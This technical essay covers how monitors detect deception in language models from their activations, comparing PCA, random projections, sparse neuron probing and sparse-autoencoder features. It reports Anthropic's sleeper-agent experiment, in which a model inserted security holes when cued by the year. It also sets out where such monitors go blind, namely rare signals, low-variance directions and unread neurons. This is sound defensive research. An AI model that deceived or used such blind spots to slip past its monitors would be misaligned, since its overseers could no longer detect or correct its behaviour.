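The following calculations are inferences from standard statistics, not published results about language models. Suppose the background has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction. In a share p of cases, deception shifts the activation by a along that direction, and in all other cases it does nothing. The shift has a mean of p·a and a mean square of p·a². Its variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

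added variance = p·a² − (p·a)² = p(1 − p)·a² ≈ p·a² when p is small

Take a shift of 10 background standard deviations, which is very large:

| Prevalence of deception | Added variance | Total variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 25 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the variance along this direction rises by only 1%. If the eigenspectrum falls as 1/rank and the direction was component 1,000, the increase would move it up about ten places, too small a change to notice on a plot of the eigenspectrum.

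Yet deceptive cases score, on average, ten standard deviations above honest ones along the deception direction. A monitor that used this direction could set its threshold at 5, halfway between the two means. If the scores are normally distributed, it would flag about three in ten million honest cases and miss the same share of deceptive ones. The separation d′ is 10 in every row of the table, although the added variance falls from 25 to 0.01.

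*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives the eigenspectrum of a model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer. Under its assumptions, the kth largest variance is proportional to the frequency of the kth most common token. A rare word therefore gets a small variance, however much it matters in the sentences where it occurs.

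The formula also shows how outlier coordinates can dominate. If one coordinate equals 8,000 at one token in a thousand and zero everywhere else, and 1,535 other coordinates each have a variance of 1, the outlier contributes a variance of about 64,000, or 98% of the total. It may be as rare as many kinds of misbehaviour, but the formula squares its size. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would remove this distortion, but would not help preserve a ten-sigma shift that happens once in 10,000 cases.

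### How many samples PCA needs to find the direction

Even with a great deal of unlabelled traffic, PCA may not find the extra 1%, because a finite sample produces high-variance directions by chance. Suppose the background has a variance of 1 in all 4,096 directions. In a sample of 100,000 activations, the top principal component would still show a variance of about 1.45, because PCA selects the direction in which random fluctuations add up the most. A real increase of 0.01 in another direction would be lost among hundreds of larger accidental ones.

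Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché worked out in 2005 where the boundary lies. With n samples and d coordinates, a single direction with extra variance stands out from the chance fluctuations only if

added variance / background variance > √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the top component of the sample is almost at right angles to the true direction, so it contains practically no information about it. Putting p·a² on the left and solving for n gives

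n > d / (p·a²)²

For d = 4,096, p = 1 in 10,000 and a = 10, PCA would need 4,096 / 0.01², or about 41 million samples, of which about 4,100 would be deceptive. A shift of 3 standard deviations would still give an AUROC of 0.98, but PCA would need about 5 billion samples. Halving the prevalence quadruples the number of samples needed.

Just past the threshold, the top component only begins to correlate with the true direction. With 82 million samples, twice the required number, the correlation would be about 0.7, and a monitor using that component would have a d′ of about 7.

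The calculation favors PCA because it assumes the background has equal variance in every direction. In real activations, a few directions have far more variance than the rest, and PCA would select those first. The builders could first rescale the directions to equal variance, but they would have to estimate the scales from the same data.

With labels, the builders need far fewer examples. If they had 41 labelled deceptive cases and plenty of honest ones, they could subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Averaging 41 cases leaves random noise of about 0.16 in each coordinate, which adds up over 4,096 coordinates to a vector of length 10, as long as the shift itself. The resulting direction has a correlation of about 0.7 with the true one. In this idealized setting, reaching the same correlation without labels takes 82 million examples.

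The threshold applies to PCA, and other unlabelled methods use other clues. The most obvious clue, unusual activation length, doesn't help much, because a ten-sigma shift adds only about 100 to a squared length that averages 4,096 in background activations, with a standard deviation of about 90. A better clue is that the shifts are rare but large. Along the true direction, the average fourth power of the score (after rescaling the variance to 1) would rise from 3 to about 4, which is much easier to detect than a 1% change in variance. But finding that direction would still require searching a 4,096-dimensional space.

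### What 99% of the variance leaves out

Builders may use PCA to save storage even if they don't expect it to find deception, assuming that keeping 99% of the variance keeps nearly everything. The number of components needed to keep 99% depends heavily on the spectrum's exponent. The table lists that number for idealized spectra with 4,096 components, and the last column shows how much of the best achievable d′ would remain if deception shifted every component by the same amount.

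| Variance falls as | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 99% of variance | Share of d′ kept at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | about 1,680 | about 3,750 | 91% |
| 1/rank^1.2 | about 560 | about 3,220 | 77% |
| 1/rank² | 6 | 60 | 0.2% |

The second entry in the last row follows from the variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.645. The variances of the components after the kth add up to roughly 1/k, minus a small correction because the list stops at 4,096. This sum falls to 1% of the total at k = 60. Jha and Reagen calculated similar figures for shorter spectra. With 2,048 components and variance falling as 1/rank², the first tenth of the components holds 99.7% of the variance.

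The last column follows from the formula for the best linear probe. If the components vary independently, each one contributes its squared shift divided by its background variance, and these contributions sum to d′². The same shift therefore contributes more in a component with less background variance, where there is less noise to obscure it. PCA ranks components by variance, so it puts these components last. In the invented example with two coordinates, the first component held 98% of the variance but had a d′ of zero.

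The 0.2% figure is an extreme case because it assumes that deception reaches even the lowest-variance components and that a monitor could learn to weight thousands of them correctly. It also assumes an exponent of 2, which is steeper than the values Jha and Reagen measured. A signal entirely within the first 60 components would survive intact. But builders can't tell which case they are in just from knowing that they kept 99% of the variance.

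### Sleeper agents and the first principal component

One well-known experiment seems to contradict this. In a 2024 post, Anthropic reported testing probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One such model answered coding questions with secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers ran PCA on activations from coding questions with and without the cue. About 45% of the way through the layers, the first principal component, which is the direction of highest variance, separated the two groups.

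But the cue was not rare in these data. The researchers deliberately included both kinds of question, though the post doesn't give the exact shares. They also ran PCA on coding questions alone, which removed much of the background variation from differences in topic. When they plotted other questions along the same component, the cue made little difference, as expected if the component reflects the coming misbehaviour and not just the year.

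One of Anthropic's probes reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.5 if the scores follow bell curves. By the formula for added variance, a shift of this size would add about three times the background variance along the probe's direction if half the questions carried the cue. If only 1 in 10,000 did, it would add about 0.1% of the background variance, and PCA on a model with 4,096 coordinates would need nearly 3 billion samples to find the shift. These figures are again inferences, and they assume that the shift stays the same size.

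Anthropic built its probes without PCA or examples of the misbehaviour. For the one with the AUROC of 99.3%, the researchers gave the model two short texts in which an assistant answers "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted one activation from the other and used the difference as the probe's direction. The same method failed on a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe was responding to something the training had added. The rarity of the misbehaviour would not have affected this probe, because the researchers didn't have to find the direction in ordinary traffic.

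The signal was also unusually strong. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions as probes, and although most performed poorly, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic suggests that the signal may have been so prominent because of how its researchers trained the cue into the models, and leaves open whether naturally arising deception would look the same.

Builders who want to shorten activations with PCA could copy the balanced data set, but it raises the variance only of the kinds of deception it contains. A kind nobody thought to include keeps its natural prevalence, and a monitor that reads only the top components could easily miss it. Builders could also choose components by something other than variance, as Yoo and Skapars do when they select the ones on which a deception probe generalizes.

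## Detecting one signal through a random projection

Monitor builders who want to keep the low-variance components can shorten activations with a random projection. In neural recordings, a few hundred random sums can preserve the distances between activity patterns. A monitor also needs the projection to preserve the separation d′, and signal processing research shows how much of it remains.

### Detection needs only one number

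Suppose deception always shifts an activation by the same vector Δ, and everything else about the activation is background noise. To detect deception, a monitor only has to decide whether the shift is present. It doesn't have to estimate all d coordinates, as it would to reconstruct the activation. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the weighted sum Δ·a, where a is the observed activation, contains all the information about whether the shift is present, so builders who know Δ can read just that one number per activation.

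Random projections are useful when a monitor's builder doesn't yet know Δ. For example, the builder might archive shortened activations today and search them next year for a newly discovered kind of deception. Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues (2010), in *Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements*, recommend random readings in such cases because the same few measurements can later be used to test for many different signals. A reading designed for one signal would detect that signal better but might be useless for another.

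Their work grew out of compressed sensing, which reconstructs whole signals from a few measurements. If only K of a signal's d coordinates are nonzero, a number of random sums proportional to K·log(d/K) is enough to recover it exactly, even if the positions of those coordinates are unknown. Detecting a known Δ requires no such sparsity. Reboredo, Renna and colleagues (2016), in *Bounds on the Number of Measurements for Reliable Compressive Classification*, suggest that telling classes of signals apart may be easier than reconstructing the signals. But with noise in every direction, the number of readings a detector needs can grow in proportion to d rather than to log d.

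### Equal noise in every direction

Suppose the background has a standard deviation of σ in every direction. If a monitor reads the full activation a and computes the score Δ·a, the mean scores with and without the shift Δ differ by ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the shift. The standard deviation of the score is σ‖Δ‖, so d′ = ‖Δ‖/σ.

Now let the monitor read y = Ra, where the rows of R are M random directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The noise in y still has a standard deviation of σ in every direction. The shift becomes RΔ, which is the part of Δ that lies within the M directions, so d′ becomes ‖RΔ‖/σ. On average, M random directions out of d capture a share M/d of a vector's squared length. Therefore

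d′ (M readings) ≈ √(M/d) · d′ (full reading)

Davenport and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability, within a fractional error that shrinks as 1/√M. For M = 410 and d = 4,096, the error is typically about 3%.

The table applies the rule to a signal with a d′ of 5 in the full reading.

| Readings (M) out of 4,096 | d′ | AUROC | Deceptive cases caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.00 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |
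| 2,048 | 3.54 | 0.99 | 89% |
| 410 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 6% |

Halving the number of readings barely changes the AUROC, but it raises the share of deceptive cases the monitor misses from 0.4% to 11%. With a tenth of the readings, the monitor misses three out of four deceptive cases, even though the AUROC still looks fairly good.

A random projection can preserve relative distances and still make the shift much harder to detect. It shortens the shift and a typical noise vector by the same factor, √(M/d), so the ratio of their lengths stays the same. But only the part of the noise along the shift interferes with detection. In the full space, the noise is spread over 4,096 directions. After the projection, it is spread over only M, so a larger fraction of it lies along the shift.

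A single random direction has a typical d′ of 5/√4,096, or about 0.08, and the squares of these values add up over the readings. The performance of M random readings therefore depends on how strongly the average coordinate responds to deception. If a wider model showed the same shift in each of its additional coordinates, M random readings would do as well as before, and the full reading would do better. If the wider model instead had the same total d′ of 5, each random reading would contribute less.

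In an earlier report, *Detection and Estimation with Compressive Measurements*, Davenport, Wakin and Baraniuk (2006) checked the rule in simulations. They took a signal with a d′ of 10 in 10,000 dimensions, drew 100 random matrices with 500 rows each, and found that even the best and worst matrices performed close to the prediction. They also compared three kinds of random weights: directions at right angles, independent draws from a bell curve, and +1s and −1s with a common scale. The results were almost identical, so a monitor could compute its projection using only additions and subtractions.

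### Correcting for the background

The background in a language model is far from equal in all directions. Let Σ be its covariance matrix, which records the variance of every coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The best linear probe then has weights Σ⁻¹Δ, and its separation is

d′² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = Δ₁²/λ₁ + Δ₂²/λ₂ + … + Δ_d²/λ_d

Here λᵢ is the background variance along the ith principal component, and Δᵢ is the size of the shift along it. As before, a shift of the same size counts for more in a low-variance direction than in a high-variance one. Statisticians call dividing by λᵢ whitening, because it amounts to rescaling all components to equal variance before looking for the shift.

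Whitening can use coordinates that contain no signal. In the invented example with two coordinates, response length moves x₁ and x₂ together. If we change the example so that deception raises only x₁, by 1.5, a probe that follows the shift reads only x₁ and gets a d′ of 0.29. The whitened probe computes 26x₁ − 25x₂, which cancels nearly all of the length effect, and its d′ is 1.07. Dropping x₂ because it doesn't respond to deception would therefore lose most of the achievable separation.

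In one simulation, modelling correlations mattered more than the number of readings. *Detection with Multimodal Dependent Data Using Low Dimensional Random Projections* (Wimalajeewa and Varshney, 2016) simulated two sensors with 1,000 values each. A detector that read a fifth as many random sums as there were values, and modelled their correlations, detected the signal perfectly and beat a detector that read every value but treated the sensors as independent. The comparison favours the first detector because the sensors were correlated only when the signal was present, so the correlation itself helped reveal the signal. In another of the paper's cases, where the sensors' values were dependent but uncorrelated, ignoring the dependence reduced performance only slightly.

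### How a random projection mixes in loud directions

Each random sum includes some of every component, so the components with large variance add noise to every reading. In the original two-coordinate example, where deception moves x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, the full reading has a d′ of 2.12. Half of all single random directions give 0.29 or less, although the √(M/d) rule would predict 1.5. Only about one in eleven reaches 1.5, because a direction has to exclude almost all of the length effect to do so.

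With more readings, the monitor can combine them so that the loud components partly cancel. LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*, provide the mathematics for this. They studied what happens when someone compresses a matrix with random weights before inverting it. In the limit of large matrices, the result is equivalent to adding a constant to every eigenvalue of the original matrix and then inverting that. The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances λᵢ. Applying the theorem to d′² is an inference, since the paper is not about detection, but it takes only one step:

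d′² (M readings) ≈ Δ₁²/(λ₁ + κ) + Δ₂²/(λ₂ + κ) + … + Δ_d²/(λ_d + κ)

The constant κ is the solution of

λ₁/(λ₁ + κ) + λ₂/(λ₂ + κ) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + κ) = M

In *Precise expressions for random projections* (2020), Dereziński, Liao and colleagues had derived the same equation for the average over many random projections, with 1/κ as the unknown.

A random projection therefore acts as if it added noise of variance κ to every direction. A signal along component i keeps a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of its d′², so it loses little when λᵢ is much larger than κ and nearly everything when λᵢ is much smaller. If all the variances equal σ², the second equation gives σ² + κ = σ²d/M. Every signal then keeps a share M/d of its d′², which means its d′ is multiplied by √(M/d), as in the earlier rule.

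Suppose K of the d directions are extremely loud and the rest are all equally quiet. A signal in the quiet directions then keeps a share (M − K)/(d − K), as if the monitor used K of its M readings to cancel the loud ones. With d = 4,096 and K = 100, the share is 10% when M = 500 and essentially zero when M = 100.

Davenport and colleagues warn that random measurements are more exposed to interference because they pick up everything. They also describe how to cancel interference that lies in a known K-dimensional subspace. The detector computes how that subspace appears in the M readings, removes those K dimensions, and looks for the signal in what remains.

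In *Compressive Classification*, Reboredo, Renna and colleagues (2013) found the same threshold by studying the error rate of the best possible classifier. In their model, the background occupies a limited number of dimensions, and there is a little measurement noise. When two classes have different means, their upper bound on the error falls exponentially as the measurement noise vanishes, but only if M exceeds the number of dimensions the background occupies. With fewer readings and the same background in both classes, the bound levels off above zero.

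### How many projections a quiet signal needs

A real eigenspectrum has no sharp boundary between high-variance and low-variance directions, so the number of readings needed depends on where the signal lies. Suppose the whole shift is along one principal component and the monitor should keep half of the original d′², which would reduce a d′ of 5 to 3.54. The share of d′² kept, λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), is one half when κ equals the background variance along the signal's component. The second equation then gives M.

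For example, if the signal is at rank 500 and variance falls as 1/rank², κ is 1/500² and component i contributes 1/(1 + (i/500)²) to the sum. Over 4,096 components, the contributions add up to about 724. The table repeats the calculation for other ranks and spectra. All of these results are inferences from the theory.

| Variance rank of the signal | Variance falls as 1/rank² | Variance falls as 1/rank | Equal variances |
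|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 60 | 2,048 |
| 100 | 154 | 373 | 2,048 |
| 500 | 724 | 1,109 | 2,048 |
| 2,000 | 2,233 | 2,229 | 2,048 |
| 4,096 | 3,217 | 2,839 | 2,048 |

With an exponent of 1.2, within the range Jha and Reagen measured, keeping half of d′² for a signal at rank 500 would take about 990 projections. Keeping 90% would take about 1,830 for the 1/rank² spectrum and 2,910 for the 1/rank spectrum.

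As a rule of thumb, M must be at least on the order of the signal's variance rank. The formula implies that, for any spectrum, M must be at least half the signal's rank for the signal to keep half of its d′², because every higher-variance component then keeps at least half too, and the shares kept by all components add up to M. A flatter spectrum requires a larger M because the many components with lower variance than the signal also take up a share of the readings.

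The proofs don't fully cover these examples. LeJeune and colleagues assume that M and d grow in proportion while the smallest nonzero variance stays above a fixed floor, but a power law has no such floor. Dereziński and colleagues' guarantee for finite matrices requires M to be smaller than the total variance divided by the largest variance, which is only 1.6 for the 1/rank² spectrum. However, they simulated steep power laws in 1,000 dimensions, and their formula matched the results closely outside the proven range. Those simulations measured the total variance that a projection misses, so directly simulating d′ along a quiet component would be a stricter test.

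All these figures assume that the monitor whitens its M readings. If it instead scored the unwhitened readings along the projected shift RΔ, the loud components would stay in the score. With 724 projections and a 1/rank² spectrum, a signal at rank 500 would then typically keep about 5% of its d′, compared with 71% after whitening. A d′ of 5 would fall to about 0.2. Whitening requires an estimate of the readings' covariance, which the builders can get from unlabeled ordinary traffic as long as deception is rare.

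### What each way of reading keeps

With any M independent linear readings, a signal along each of the d components would keep some share of its d′². By standard linear algebra, these shares add up to exactly M, so the choice of readings only determines how that total is divided among the components. The table shows the division for 724 readings when variance falls as 1/rank².

| Variance rank of the signal | Top 724 PCs | 724 random projections | 724 random projections after whitening all 4,096 components |
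|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 96% | 18% |
| 500 | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 6% | 18% |
| 4,096 | 0% | 1.5% | 18% |

PCA keeps only the highest-variance components. A random projection also favours these components, because they contribute more to every sum, but it has no sharp cutoff. A random projection of rank 1,000 would reduce a signal's d′ from 5 in the full activation space to about 2.2, while the top 724 PCs would contain no trace of the signal.

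Builders who suspect that the deception signal is in the quiet components can whiten the full activation before projecting it. Every component then keeps the same share, M/d. No method can guarantee every component a larger share, because the average is M/d whatever the readings are. But signals in loud components, which an ordinary random projection keeps almost intact, also fall to 18%. Builders who know something about where the deception signal is can do better by concentrating their readings there.

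### Random coordinates instead of random sums

A monitor can also read M coordinates picked at random, which requires less computation than a random projection. Computing 724 random weighted sums of 4,096 coordinates takes about 3 million multiplications per activation if the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, while picking coordinates takes none.

If a monitor reads a random subset of M coordinates, and the noise is independent with equal variance in every coordinate, the average share of d′² that survives is M/d, as for random sums. When the signal is confined to a few coordinates, the result varies more than it does for random sums, because the subset may miss the signal entirely or capture more than the average share. Suppose deception shifts ten coordinates equally, and the monitor reads a tenth of the 4,096. It has a 35% chance of reading none of the ten and a 26% chance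 of reading two or more. Reading two or more would give it a higher d′ than random sums, which would almost always give a d′ close to 1.58.

When the background is unequal, the result depends on how its principal components relate to the coordinates. LeJeune and colleagues note that their result for plain inversion holds for any set of readings with a completely random orientation. If the principal components point in random directions relative to the coordinates, a random subset of coordinates meets this condition, so the κ formula applies. The 2020 paper *How to reduce dimension with PCA and random projections?* derives limiting equations of the same form for random sampling and random projection.

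Language models don't satisfy this condition perfectly, because some have a few coordinates with very large values. Nearly every random sum includes such an outlier, while a random tenth of the coordinates leaves out any given outlier 90% of the time. But a monitor that whitens its readings can cancel an outlier by giving up about one reading, so outliers are a weak reason to prefer single coordinates over random sums.

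A compromise is to mix the coordinates with a fast transform and then sample the results. One standard method flips the signs of random coordinates, applies a Hadamard transform, and keeps M of the outputs. For 4,096 coordinates, the transform takes about 49,000 operations, all additions and subtractions. LeJeune and colleagues found in experiments that commonly used fast methods match their extended theory.

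### When deception has no fixed direction

Everything so far assumes that deception shifts the average activation. It could instead push activations one way in some cases and the opposite way in others. If these shifts cancelled out, honest and deceptive activations would have the same mean, and a linear probe would have a d′ of zero however many coordinates it read. A monitor could still look for a change in the spread of the activations, but it would need a nonlinear score.

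Random readings can work here too. Reboredo and colleagues' 2013 paper gives an example with six dimensions and two classes that have the same mean. One class occupies two dimensions and the other three, and together they span four. With three or four random readings, the classification error goes to zero as the measurement noise vanishes, but with one or two it levels off above zero. Their 2016 paper extends the analysis to many classes and finds that designed readings are most useful when there are few classes (deception detection has two, deceptive and honest) and each is spread over many dimensions.

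In *Compressive Detection of Random Subspace Signals*, Razavi, Valkama and Cabric (2015) give an example of a designed reading. Their detector measures the directions where the signal would add the most variance and those where it would add the least, then compares the energy in the two sets. It doesn't need to know how strong the background noise is, because if the noise is equal in every direction, both sets have the same energy per measurement when the signal is absent. Like any designed reading, it works only if its builders already know where the signal lies.

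### Random directions in language models

Two experiments have used single random directions as probes, with very different results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe can distinguish evaluation prompts from real user prompts. The evaluation prompts came from MASK, an honesty test, and the user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.7 or more. Ten random directions at each layer stayed close to 0.5 in all six models.

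The equal-variance rule predicts this. An AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, so a random direction in a model with 4,096 coordinates would typically have a d′ of about 0.01 and an AUROC within a few thousandths of 0.5.

In Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. If the background variance had been equal across all 4,096 coordinates, it should have reached only about 55%, even though the trained probe had a d′ of about 3.5. A random direction's typical d′ is roughly the length of the shift between the two groups divided by the square root of the total background variance, so these two quantities were probably similar in size. Such a large shift fits Anthropic's finding that the first principal component separated the two groups, and it means that a modest number of random projections would probably have been enough to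 catch those sleeper agents.

Neither experiment trained a probe on many random projections at once, which is the case the κ formula describes. Builders could test the formula by training whitened probes on 100, 500 and 2,000 random projections of the same labelled activations, then comparing their separations with the full-width probe's on new examples. With few labels, a probe on fewer readings might even separate new examples better than the full-width probe, because the extra κ acts like a penalty on large weights. *Asymptotic Analysis of an Ensemble of Randomly Projected Linear Discriminants* (2020) proves a related result for linear classifiers, that averaging over many random projections has the same effect as adding a constant to the estimated background variances. Statisticians often add such a constant deliberately when they have too little data.

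## Reading a few chosen neurons or sparse-autoencoder features

Random readings suit builders who don't know where the deception signal lies. Builders with labelled examples can instead look for the coordinates that respond to deception and read only those, a method researchers call sparse probing. This could make M as small as one number per activation if a single neuron carries the signal. But no small selection will capture much of a signal spread thinly over thousands of neurons.

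### How sparse probing works

Suppose the builders want the ten best neurons out of 4,096. There are more than 10²⁹ possible sets of ten, too many to try, so they rank the neurons instead. They commonly subtract each neuron's average activation over the honest cases from its average over the deceptive ones, and put the largest differences first. They then keep the top k neurons, fit a new linear probe to those alone, and measure its accuracy on examples they haven't used yet. They repeat this for other values of k.

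How accuracy grows with k is a clue to how the model stores the signal. The table shows the AUROC for three invented cases. In all three, the full activation has a d′ of 2.5, the noise is independent across neurons, the ranking is correct and the weights are optimal.

| Neurons kept (k) | Signal in one neuron | Signal spread evenly over ten | Signal spread evenly over all 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
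| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 4,096 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Ranking neurons one at a time can discard useful ones. In the two-coordinate example where deception raises only x₁, x₂ ranks last because its average is the same in both groups, yet dropping it cuts d′ from 1.07 to 0.29. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) partly avoid this problem by fitting a probe to a few hundred neurons together, dropping the ones with the smallest weights, and refitting, repeating until one neuron is left. But they pick the starting set by differences in averages, so a neuron like x₂ could be excluded before the first fit.

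### Features with their own neuron and features that share

Gurnee and colleagues used this method to look for more than 100 features in seven models from Pythia, a family of open research models. They define a feature as a property of the text that most people would recognise, such as being in French. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but the study shows both extremes of the table above.

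Some neurons responded almost exclusively to one feature. The researchers found one neuron that was active almost only on French text, another for code in the programming language Go, and another for US patent documents. To check that the models used these neurons, the researchers set them to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted the next token. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, it raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

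The result was different for compound words such as "social security", which means something that neither word means alone. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to the pair but not to either word in other contexts. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that seemed to do this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably identified "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed, because few other phrases activate all three at once.

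A probe may fail with one neuron and succeed with several because the feature is broad, rather than because neurons are shared in this way. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, and a probe for "athlete" would need all of them even if each responded to only one sport. Likewise, a sparse probe for deception would need several neurons if the model had separate ones for false statements, evasive wording and omissions.

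All these neurons are inside the feed-forward blocks, where the model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. This encourages features to line up with single coordinates during training. Many probes instead read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect features to line up with coordinates there, so keeping ten coordinates of the residual stream is much less likely to work than keeping ten feed-forward neurons.

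Another of their neurons seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95, a measure that combines the share of titles it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In raw counts, though, titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activity. The rest came from section headings, which hardly affected the score because they were so rare among the randomly chosen non-title tokens. A "deception neuron" could similarly pass a test against random honest responses, then raise false alarms on some unusual kind of honest text.

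### Superposition and interference

Sharing neurons is one form of superposition. In general, a model gives each feature a direction in activation space and adds up the directions of the features that are present:

a = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_m f_m

Here a is the activation, f_j is the direction of feature j, and z_j is how strongly that feature is present, usually zero. If m is larger than the width d, the directions can't all be at right angles. A linear probe with weights w for feature 1, scaled so that w·f₁ = 1, gives the score

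w·a = z₁ + z₂(w·f₂) + … + z_m(w·f_m)

Everything after z₁ is interference. Each feature that is present shifts the score by its strength times its overlap with the probe.

A rough calculation, which is an inference and not a published result, shows how much the signs of these overlaps matter. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose 100 other features are present, each with strength 1. If their overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and together they typically shift the score by √100/64, or 0.16. A monitored feature of strength 1 then has a d′ of about 6.4. If all 100 overlaps have the same sign, they shift the score by 100/64, or 1.56, which is more than the monitored feature contributes.

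*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how wide a layer must be to rule out such failures. The requirement is that all m features be readable within a small error whenever a text contains at most k of them.

If the decoder can be non-linear, a width on the order of k·log(m/k) is enough. This is the classic compressed sensing result. The decoder searches for a small set of features that would add up to the observed activation. If a linear probe must be able to read every feature, the width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and a width on the order of k²·log m is enough.

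The k² comes from the worst case, in which the errors from k features all have the same sign. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap must then stay below ε/k. The overlaps of random directions shrink as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many coordinates. The log m appears because the largest accidental overlap grows with the number of features.

The harder part of the proof shows that no arrangement of directions does much better. Garg and colleagues consider the m × m table of overlaps between every probe and every feature direction. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and a low rank must have a large entry off the diagonal. The same holds for the smaller table for any large subset of the features, so interfering pairs must be common. With enough such pairs, some probe responds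 noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its score in the same direction, and a text containing those k makes the probe wrong. Garg and colleagues also show that the limit still holds when the probe's score is passed through a threshold or another simple nonlinear function.

The bounds leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate the number of neurons for a given k and m. They do show that k, the number of features present at once, matters more than m, the number stored. Doubling k multiplies k²·log m by four, while squaring m only doubles it. A layer can therefore hold a very large number of linearly readable features as long as few are present at once.

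They also concern reading every feature under the worst combination of the others. A deception monitor has to read only one feature, or a few, so it can need far fewer coordinates. In the example with random signs, a monitor that reads one feature from M randomly chosen coordinates has a d′ of about √(M/100), which is 3.2 with 1,024 coordinates and 1 with 100. This matches the √(M/d) rule for random projections. The monitor could do worse if the interference isn't random. For example, an honest story about a con artist might activate dozens of features that all overlap with the deception probe in the same direction.

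### What a fixed selection of neurons misses

A monitor built by sparse probing reads a fixed list of coordinates and completely misses any signal in the others. If it read a random tenth of the coordinates, it would miss a ten-neuron signal 35% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, it would have to read 37% of the coordinates, or 78% if only three neurons carried the signal.

Choosing neurons with labelled examples avoids this for the kinds of deception in the examples, but it may not help with other kinds. Suppose the builders keep the 100 best neurons out of 4,096 for detecting false statements, and a model later conceals something using ten unrelated neurons. The monitor has a 78% chance of reading none of the ten. The two kinds of deception may well share neurons, which would make a complete miss less likely, but the builders can't learn that from examples of only one kind.

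Gurnee and colleagues point out a related problem. If several neurons carry the same information in the training examples, a sparse probe keeps only one. On new examples the neurons may carry different information, and the probe may have kept the wrong one.

### Reading SAE features instead

A monitor can instead read chosen features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE computes each feature as a weighted sum of all d coordinates, which it sets to zero unless the sum is large enough. It then adds up the directions of the active features to approximate the original activation, and it is trained to do this accurately with few active features. If this works as intended, the directions it learns are the f_j that superposition mixed together.

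Using SAE features doesn't reduce how much of the activation a monitor must read, because computing each feature requires all d coordinates. It does reduce storage, since an archive can keep a few features instead of the full activation. It could also reduce the number of labels needed. A probe on one SAE feature is a linear probe with a threshold, but its direction comes from a dictionary that the SAE learned without labels, so the builders choose a direction instead of fitting thousands of weights.

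An idealised calculation, again an inference, shows how large this saving could be. Suppose a deception feature has a d′ of 2, the background has equal variance in all 4,096 directions, and the builders have 20 deceptive and 20 honest examples. If they build a probe by subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one across the full width, noise in those averages reduces the probe's d′ to about 0.2, for an AUROC of 0.56. Now suppose an SAE with 131,072 features includes one that matches the deception direction exactly. With so few examples, the best irrelevant feature will appear by chance to have a d′ of about 1.4. The true feature will usually appear to have a higher d′, so the builders will probably pick it and get an AUROC of 0.92.

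The same calculation shows that sparse probing can make a worthless feature look useful. The feature can reach a d′ of 1.4, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.84, if researchers test it on the examples they used to choose it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guards against this when it chooses 1, 20 or 100 features for a probe. It repeatedly chooses features on four fifths of the training data and checks the result on the remaining fifth, then measures the final accuracy on separate test texts. It also compares the chosen features with 20 picked at random.

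### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether real SAEs deliver this advantage. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they ranked the SAE features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a linear probe to them. They used activations from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

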